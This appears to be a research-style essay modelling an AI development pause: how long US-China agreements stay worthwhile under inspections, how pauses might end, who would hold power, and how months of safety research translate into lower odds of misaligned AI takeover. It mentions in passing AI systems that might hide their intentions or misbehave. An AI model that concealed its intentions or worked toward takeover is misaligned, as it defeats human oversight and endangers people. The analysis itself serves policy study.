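This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. Gan sets the cost of inspections at 27m for each country, where m is the monthly discovery rate. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so inspections are worth their cost only if m is at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

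| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Discovery rate needed per month | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough inspections, even though the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

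Better terms can extend the agreement. If inspectors also verify that the follower does as much safety research as the leader, pausing together becomes safer and more attractive, and cooperation remains worthwhile until month 25.5. If inspections cost half as much, it remains worthwhile through month 31.8. Cooperation doesn't break down at that point, because the pause in Gan's example is scheduled to end at month 36, before a cheater could catch up.

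Plan A's pause is much longer. The United States and China would make their agreement in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040. Under Gan's equations, cooperation in a five-year pause would be worthwhile until about month 37 if inspections cost half of Gan's original figure, or about month 42 if the countries also matched their safety research. For cooperation to last almost to the end, inspections would have to cost about a sixth of the original figure. Even then, in the last months a country would have only about five weeks to discover a secret advance and respond.

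The comparison is rough because Gan's pause starts when AI automates software engineering and Plan A's starts once AI matches top human experts. Plan A also allows six years to build an inspection system first, which might make inspections much cheaper.

### Whether the assumptions favour the result

The table shows how much the date in *Agreements Have a Clock* depends on its inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
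|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of control after a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The leader could also cheat faster as its compute grows | 12.4 |
| The follower gets 41 percent of its progress from the leader, instead of 81 | 2.5 |
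| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |
| The takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Most of the model's simplifications make agreements look more durable than they might be. Gan assumes that a country can restart at once and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. He also assumes that the follower's own research is very weak, which seems doubtful for a country with several large AI companies. Because the model leaves out better methods, it makes a late breakout look slower than it would be.

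But Gan treats even a temporary loss of the lead as decisive, which makes agreements look less durable. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still completes the takeoff period first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating. Governments could also renew an agreement repeatedly, which often makes cooperation easier, or find cheaper ways to inspect.

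The results depend as much on the invented values as on the technology. When Gan replaces the game's catastrophe risks with those from his main scenario, cooperation is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that a country wouldn't restart development even after catching the other cheating, so its threat to restart isn't believable. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, pausing brings too little benefit to justify inspections, and cooperation ends almost immediately.

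Month 18.9 isn't a forecast, as Gan says. The more reliable result is that catch-up time shrinks while compute grows. Governments could stop this by freezing the number of chips, which would keep catch-up time at about 12 months, at least until someone found better methods or built a hidden data centre. The AI Futures Project thinks governments should start limiting hidden compute now.

### Three ways a pause could end

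Governments could lift a pause once a stated condition is met. This gives the best chance of removing risk, because the research would be finished and the inspectors would still be in place after the restart. But the condition must be one that developers can meet. Barnett argued in 2023 that nobody could prove an AI system safe if it might be hiding its intentions. He doubted developers could meet such a standard in six months or even in decades.

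A condition for ending a pause would be easier to check if it concerned institutions rather than the safety of the next system. For instance, governments could require working inspections at every large data centre before anyone restarts. That wouldn't show that the next system was safe, but it would mean somebody could stop it if tests went badly. A sensible agreement would probably need both an institutional condition and a safety condition that requires much less than proof.

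A pause could also collapse if one country cheated or a new government withdrew. Researchers would keep what they had learned, but the plans for a gradual restart would probably be lost, and both countries would have a reason to hurry. In Gan's model, cheating ends the pause even when inspectors catch it, because the other country responds by restarting. His cheapest deterrent catches cheating in time in only 32 percent of cases, which is enough to make cheating unattractive but not to prevent it. If a pause collapses, it removes risk only to the extent that the research done during it was worth more than the time lost in the hurried restart.

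Barnett was more worried that a pause would never end. He gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. Governments might keep extending a temporary pause, regulate AI so strictly that nobody could build it, or ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning. He added that governments would be even more reluctant to lift a pause if people expected a sudden jump in capabilities afterward.

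His example of an extended pause is Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which became part of a complete phase-out. But Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had extended the lives of its plants only in 2010, so the moratorium returned it to an earlier policy. Governments have lifted other restrictions. The United States, for example, stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous in 2014 and resumed three years later. Even a three-year pause would be too long for a country pausing AI alone if a rival could catch up in one year.

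A permanent ban would remove the risk from more advanced AI for as long as governments could enforce it. People would also lose the benefits, including protection that advanced AI might have offered against other dangers. Barnett, like Belrose, expected cheaper hardware to make enforcement steadily harder. If the price of computing kept halving every two or three years, the decline would offset even an elevenfold increase in chip prices in about a decade. A ban that later became unenforceable would have postponed the risk and left a very large overhang. Yudkowsky and Soares would still consider a ban lasting decades a success if researchers used the time to solve the problem.

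### Who would hold power

Barnett thought that keeping a ban in place for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, so other countries would need a way to stop it. He compared the problem to tax havens, which governments have failed to eliminate even though the reward for becoming one is much smaller. As training became cheaper, the authorities would have to monitor ordinary computers and perhaps restrict the publication of research. He also feared that political habits formed under such a regime would outlast it, just as communist rule still influences politics in eastern Germany.

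Barnett agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state. He would accept a police state if a catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the evidence for that was too weak.

Greenblatt thinks very fast progress would concentrate power more than a pause would, and expects power over AI to be so concentrated anyway that enforcing a short slowdown would add little to that. Enforcement might even spread power, because more people and governments would have to oversee the companies.

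Barnett's warning about a police state concerns a pause lasting decades, while Greenblatt's plan calls for one or two years, so their arguments conflict less than they seem to. During a pause that short, inspectors could concentrate on a small number of very large data centres and leave everyone else alone. Barnett would reply that a two-year pause can turn into a twenty-year one, and that governments seldom give up new powers. He also worried in 2025 about the authority needed to enforce even a one-year pause. Greenblatt's argument depends on AI progress being very fast. If the transition would take many years without a pause, other people would already have time to respond, and the new powers would be harder to justify.

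Plan A falls between these cases, since it would regulate AI for about a decade and pause it for half of that. The design of the rules would matter a lot over such a period. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on compute can apply equally to every company, so a government would find it hard to use against one it disliked. Rules based on judgments of risk would give officials much more room for abuse. The project also suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing and then have their memories wiped, so that inspectors could check a company without keeping all its secrets.

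## Turning months of delay into a change in the probability of catastrophe

A year of extra safety research can remove 36 percentage points from one person's estimate of the risk and less than 3 from another's, even if both agree about how good the research is. They can agree because research, at least in the models used here, removes a fraction of whatever hazard lies ahead. A formula based on that fraction can combine the benefit of research with the effects of a rebound and the danger of waiting:

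P = 1 − e^(−[w + R × e^(−s×m) × H])

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Cumulative hazard without a pause | 1.386 |
| m | Months of ordinary safety research gained | 12 |
| s | Safety productivity, the rate at which each of those months lowers later hazard | 0.086 |
| R | Factor by which the rebound multiplies hazard after the pause | 1 |
| w | Hazard during the pause itself | 0 |

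H is −ln(1 − P), where P is the probability of catastrophe without a pause, so a P of 75 percent gives an H of 1.386. Research multiplies this hazard by e^(−s×m), and the rebound multiplies it by R. Adding the hazard of the waiting period gives the new total, and 1 − e^(−total) converts it back into a probability.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan fitted s to the AI Futures Project's judgments and got 0.086. At that value, every eight months of ordinary safety research halves the later hazard. In the main example, s × m = 1.032 and e^(−1.032) = 0.356. The hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.356 × 1.386 = 0.494, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 39 percent.

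The next table applies the same productivity to other starting risks and other amounts of research, still with R = 1 and w = 0.

| Risk without a pause | 6 months gained | 12 months gained | 24 months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 81% | 44% |
| 75% | 56% | 39% | 16% |
| 25% | 16% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 1.3% |
| 4% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Because s and m appear only as a product, the six-month column also gives the result for 12 months of research at half the productivity. If research is half as productive as Gan assumes, a year of it lowers a 75 percent risk only to 56 percent.

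Gan gets 40 percent instead of 39 because he includes a small hazard during the pause. Existing systems start with a hazard of 0.00235 a month, which falls as researchers learn, so w totals about 0.018 over the year.

### Counting the months that a rebound takes back

The value of m equals the length of the pause only if developers return to their old pace afterwards. If they advance faster, researchers lose some of the time they would have had before dangerous systems arrived, and m is smaller by that number of months.

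In Gan's model, a developer that restarts at full speed after a 12-month pause reaches the first gains in capability a year late but the last ones only 5.2 months late. Most of the danger comes near the end, so the average delay, weighted by the danger at each level of capability, is about 6 months.

R accounts for a different effect of the rebound: passing through each level quickly may make that level more or less dangerous. For a pause in which nobody learned anything, the hazards calculated earlier imply R = 0.855 if speed doesn't affect the danger of each gain. This is below 1 because people spend less time with each dangerous system. If the danger of each gain rises in proportion to speed, R is 1.06.

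| 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period | w | R | m | Risk, from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart at the old pace | 0.018 | 1 | 12 | 40% |
| Full-speed restart, speed doesn't affect the danger of each gain | 0.018 | 0.855 | 6 | 52% |
| Full-speed restart, the danger of each gain rises in proportion to speed | 0.018 | 1.06 | 6 | 59% |
| As in the second row, but capability compute moves to safety during the pause | 0.011 | 0.855 | 20 | 20% |

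In the last row, researchers learn 2.16 times as fast for 12 months, which equals about 26 months at the ordinary rate, and the rebound cancels 6 of those. Using one average for m is a simplification, but it seems to make little difference here. Gan simulated almost the same policy, with the pause starting in month 1.5, and also got 20 percent.

When research achieved nothing, restarting at full speed left less risk than returning to the old pace (70 percent against almost 76), as long as speed didn't make each gain more dangerous. When research is productive, the slower restart leaves less risk because it preserves another six months of research, which lowers risk more than shortening the exposure by restarting at full speed.

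### How bad a rebound would have to be

A pause fails to lower risk if the rebound cancels everything researchers gained. Setting the new hazard equal to the old one gives the break-even value of R:

R* = e^(s×m) × (1 − w/H)

If w = 0, a year of research at Gan's rate gives R* = e^(1.032) ≈ 2.8. Development after the pause would have to be 2.8 times as hazardous as it would have been without the pause, with research held constant, to cancel the year's gain. This threshold is the same whether someone starts out expecting a 10 percent or a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

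The test is easier to fail if s or m is smaller. R* falls to about 1.7 if productivity is halved or if a full-speed restart limits the gain to 6 months, and to 1.3 if both happen. That is still above the 1.06 that results if danger rises in proportion to speed.

The same calculation shows how much more dangerous faster progress would have to be before a pause increased risk. For the early pause in which nobody learned anything, the break-even point came when doubling the speed made each gain about 56 percent more dangerous. If s = 0.043, doubling the speed would have to make each gain about 3.4 times as dangerous, and if s = 0.086, between six and seven times. Belrose's argument that a pause would increase risk therefore depends at least as much on her doubts about safety research as on her fear of a jump.

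Hazard during the pause matters more when the starting risk is low. Suppose existing systems add 0.024 of hazard over a one-year pause, and more advanced AI would have removed it. At a starting risk of 75 percent, this makes little difference, since R* only falls from 2.81 to 2.76. At 10 percent, R* falls to 2.2. At 2 percent, H is only 0.020, so the year of waiting adds more hazard than the dangerous systems would have carried in total, and no amount of safety research can make up for it.

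### Why a month has no fixed value

With s = 0.086, the first month of research lowers a 75 percent risk by 3 percentage points, a 25 percent risk by 1.8, and a 4 percent risk by about 0.3. In all three cases, the cumulative hazard falls by about 8 percent.

A very high risk falls slowly at first, because catastrophe would remain likely even with much less hazard. If the risk starts at 99 percent, the first month of delay removes less than half a percentage point. The first year removes 18 points and the second removes 36, although research is equally productive in both. At this level of risk, the results of the first few months can therefore understate what a long pause would achieve. A month of delay removes the most points when the cumulative hazard is 1, which corresponds to a 63 percent risk.

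The value of a month also depends on when it comes. If developers afterwards repeat the path they would have followed anyway, the cumulative hazard saved by one more month of waiting is approximately

s × (hazard still ahead) − (monthly hazard of existing systems)

At the start of Gan's takeoff period, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. Multiplying by the 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 2.9 percentage points. By month 15.9, an extra month with the usual amount of safety research achieves nothing, because little of the danger is still ahead and existing systems are very dangerous. If all compute serves customers during the pause, this happens by month 14.8, because researchers learn only half as fast.

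The number of percentage points by which a policy lowers risk depends on the starting risk. Gan's policy of moving compute from customers to safety research, which involves no delay, lowers a 75 percent risk by 24 points but a 25 percent risk by only 11, although it cuts the cumulative hazard by about 48 percent in both cases. The 24-point reduction therefore can't be applied to a different starting risk, though the proportional reduction in hazard might be.

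Even the proportion may not carry over to someone who expects little danger. If they expect little because alignment seems easy, each month of research could remove more of the risk than Gan assumes. Someone else might expect little danger because AI seems unlikely to try to take over at all, but that belief gives no reason to raise or lower s.

### What people have predicted

Published predictions can be converted into the same units, although they describe different events and different kinds of delay. Two are Greenblatt's, and one of these is his proposal, in reply to Barnett, for a two-year hold. The other is in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which estimates the risk of takeover under five levels of support for safety work. The estimates range from 75 percent when hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort (Plan E) to 7 percent in a Plan A that allows ten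 years for the work.

The last column of the table shows each predicted fall in hazard spread evenly over the months of delay, with R = 1 and w = 0.

| Prediction | Event | Risk without delay | Delay | Risk with delay | Implied s per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover during the takeoff period | 75% | Limits on each company's risk, for no stated length of time | About 40% | 0.083, if treated as 12 months |
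| Greenblatt's reply to Barnett, 2025 | Misaligned AI takeover | 30% | Two years, once AI can do all safety work | 15–20% | 0.020–0.033 |
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | AI takeover | 75% (Plan E) | Ten years, with far more support (Plan A) | 7% | 0.025 at most |
| Barnett, 2025 | Human extinction caused directly by AI within 30 years | 4% | One year | Little change | Near 0 |

The AI Futures Project's figures deserve the most caution, because Gan's value of s depends on them. The group offered them "for the sake of example" to illustrate regulation, and Gan then treated that regulation as a 12-month pause.

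The example's arithmetic doesn't fit a year's delay very well. The group says that a 40 percent risk, shared among three companies, is roughly 1 percent a month for each. At that rate, the three would reach a cumulative hazard of 0.51, equivalent to a 40 percent risk, in 17 months, which is about as long as the takeoff period would last at full speed. If regulation added a year, the monthly figure for each company would be closer to 0.6 percent, which the group may have rounded up to 1.

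The group also expects this kind of regulation to reduce risk in ways that have little to do with time, such as by encouraging companies to choose safer designs and withdraw models that misbehave. If such measures account for half of the fall in log hazard, s for the extra time alone is about 0.04. I would therefore put more weight on the result at half of Gan's productivity, where a year lowers a 75 percent risk to 56 percent, than on the headline figure of 39 percent.

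Greenblatt's figures imply an even lower s, even though about 70 percent of the effort during his two-year hold goes to alignment. He may expect harder problems. His hold also starts later than Gan's, so some of the easier progress would already have happened. His comparison of Plans A and E gives only an upper limit on the effect of time, because the plans also differ in political support and effort.

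Other forecasts give a starting risk but don't estimate how delay would change it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. At Gan's productivity, a year of research would lower the Samotsvety figure to about 10 percent and the survey medians to between 2 and 4 percent. At half that productivity, they would fall to about 16 percent and between 3 and 6 percent.

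### When a year of delay pays for itself

A fall in risk still has to be compared with what people lose by waiting. If a catastrophe is as bad as a fraction L of all people dying, and a year's delay is as bad as a fraction C dying, then the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than C/L.

Greenblatt estimated both fractions, counting only people alive today. He guessed with very low confidence that a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, which includes a one in four chance of extinction. Because survivors might also be mistreated, he treated a takeover as about as bad as 60 percent of people dying. He estimated the loss from a year's delay at 0.5 percent. A year's delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the probability of takeover by 0.005/0.6, or about 0.83 percentage points.

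That lowers the risk from 30 percent to 29.2 percent, a reduction of about one thirty-sixth, which Greenblatt rounds to one fortieth. It requires a safety productivity of only about 0.003 a month, far below the 0.020 to 0.033 implied by his estimate of what two years would achieve.

Barnett's 4 percent is the probability of extinction, so L = 1. If the loss from a year's delay is 0.5 percent, as Greenblatt assumes, the risk has to fall by an eighth, from 4 to 3.5 percent, which requires s to be about 0.011. If the loss is 0.75 percent, the share of people who die each year, the pause has to remove nearly a fifth of the risk, and s has to be about 0.018.

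Barnett would probably judge the harm to be greater still, because of the other benefits people would miss and the powers needed to enforce a pause. If these harms made a year's delay as bad as 2 percent of people dying, a pause would have to halve his 4 percent risk to be worthwhile, which requires an s of about 0.06.

Swapping the two men's assumptions shows which disagreement matters most. The table gives the benefit of an extra year of research as a percentage of people saved. It uses Greenblatt's more optimistic productivity estimate and, for Barnett, an invented value close to zero.

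| Assumptions about risk and harm | s = 0.033 | s = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: 30% risk, as bad as three fifths dying | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Barnett: 4% risk, everyone dies | 1.3% | 0.05% |

If the loss from a year's delay is 0.5 percent, the delay is worthwhile in the left column and a mistake in the right one, whoever is right about the size of the risk. The decision then depends on whether research would achieve anything. The size of the risk becomes decisive if the loss is larger. At 2 percent, for example, a productive pause would still be worthwhile with Greenblatt's estimate of the risk but not with Barnett's.

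Greenblatt's and Barnett's estimates of extinction risk are also closer than their headline numbers. Greenblatt's 30 percent is conditional on transformative AI arriving, which he considers 85 percent likely. Multiplying these two figures by the one in four chance that a takeover kills everyone gives about a 6 percent chance of extinction, compared with Barnett's 4 percent. Most of the gap between their starting risks comes from takeovers that leave some people alive, which Barnett considers much less bad than Greenblatt does.

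In another exchange, a critic of pausing assumed a 2 percent risk that AI would kill everyone, and that a ten-year pause would halve this risk. About 68 million people would die in each of those years. If AI would have saved all of them, the pause would result in 680 million deaths, or about 8.3 percent of humanity, while lowering the risk of everyone dying by 1 percentage point.

The assumed halving of the risk over ten years, which the critic called optimistic, implies an s of only about 0.006, roughly a fifteenth of Gan's value. With Gan's value, the first year of delay would lower the risk from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. That gain of 1.3 points exceeds the 0.83 points lost by delaying, so one year would be worthwhile even with such a low starting risk. A second year would not be worthwhile, because it would gain less than half a point.

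The other participant accepted that a pause is not worthwhile for people alive today if it removes less than about 1 percentage point of risk a year, but expected it to remove notably more. If future generations are also counted, as in the models of waiting times discussed earlier, delay would be worthwhile at much smaller reductions.

### When nobody knows how productive research is

Predictions of s run from almost 0 to 0.08. The correct way to combine them is to calculate the probability of catastrophe for each value of s and then average the probabilities. Putting the average s into the formula generally gives the wrong answer.

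Suppose a pause gains 12 months and s is equally likely to be 0 or 0.172. A 75 percent risk then stays at 75 percent if s is 0 and falls to 16 percent if s is 0.172, for an average of 46 percent. Putting the average s, 0.086, into the formula gives only 39 percent. Compared with that figure, an s of 0 adds 36 percentage points to the risk, but an s of 0.172 removes only 23, because successful research soon leaves little risk to remove.

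When the starting risk is 99 percent, uncertainty about s makes a pause look more valuable. The risk either stays at 99 percent or falls to 44 percent, and the average of 72 percent is lower than the 81 percent calculated from the average s. In general, a little uncertainty about s makes a pause look more valuable if the risk remaining after the pause would be above 63 percent, and less valuable if it would be below.

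A more realistic spread would be four equally weighted values: 0 for Barnett, 0.020 and 0.033 for Greenblatt, and 0.086 for Gan. Their average is about 0.035.

| Months gained | Average of the four results, from 75% | Result at the average s |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 60% |
| 24 | 49% | 45% |
| 60 | 32% | 16% |

The shortcut makes little difference for a one-year pause, but for a five-year pause it makes the remaining risk look half as large as it is. Nearly 19 of the 32 points that remain come from the one in four chance that research does nothing to reduce the risk, and a longer pause can't remove them. It would be worth finding out in the first year or two whether research is having any effect. The five-year figures also assume that research stays equally productive throughout, which is optimistic if researchers solve the easier problems first.

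Our estimates of s and H may also be correlated. If alignment is hard, the starting risk is high and research probably makes slow progress. Suppose there is an even chance of a hard world, with a 99 percent risk and s = 0, or an easier one, with a 51 percent risk and s = 0.172. The average risk is 75 percent. A year of research lowers the risk to 9 percent in the easier world but leaves it unchanged in the hard one, so the average falls to 54 percent. If s and H were independent, it would fall to about 51 percent.

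Changing s while leaving H alone can also mislead, because H already includes the benefit of the safety research developers do even at full speed. If research is half as productive as Gan assumed and the systems are just as dangerous as before, the risk without a pause rises from 75 percent to 93.5 percent. Twelve months of research would then lower it to about 80 percent. The earlier fall from 75 to 56 percent applies to someone who is confident in the 75 percent and doubts only how much additional research would help.

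Instead of averaging, a regulator might want a rule that works even if research is disappointing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines a promise to keep the combined hazard from all companies below 0.0492 a month while delaying no level of capability by more than a year. Without any safety research, the most capable model in the scenario would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use. That is 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times.

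If every chip is devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at Gan's value of s, and the whole reduction takes about 17 months. The takeoff period can last at most 30 months, which is the 18 months it takes at full speed plus the permitted year of delay. If s is below about 0.049, which is 57 percent of Gan's value, no rule can achieve the whole reduction within those 30 months.

Gan finds a policy that works if s is at least about 0.059. The developer spends a year using all its compute on safety research, then follows its original path a year late while putting its spare compute into safety too. At that productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get no service until month 30, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received. But Greenblatt's predictions imply an s of 0.033 or less. If research is that unproductive and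 the danger is as great as in Gan's scenario, a government would have to accept a longer delay or a higher limit on risk.
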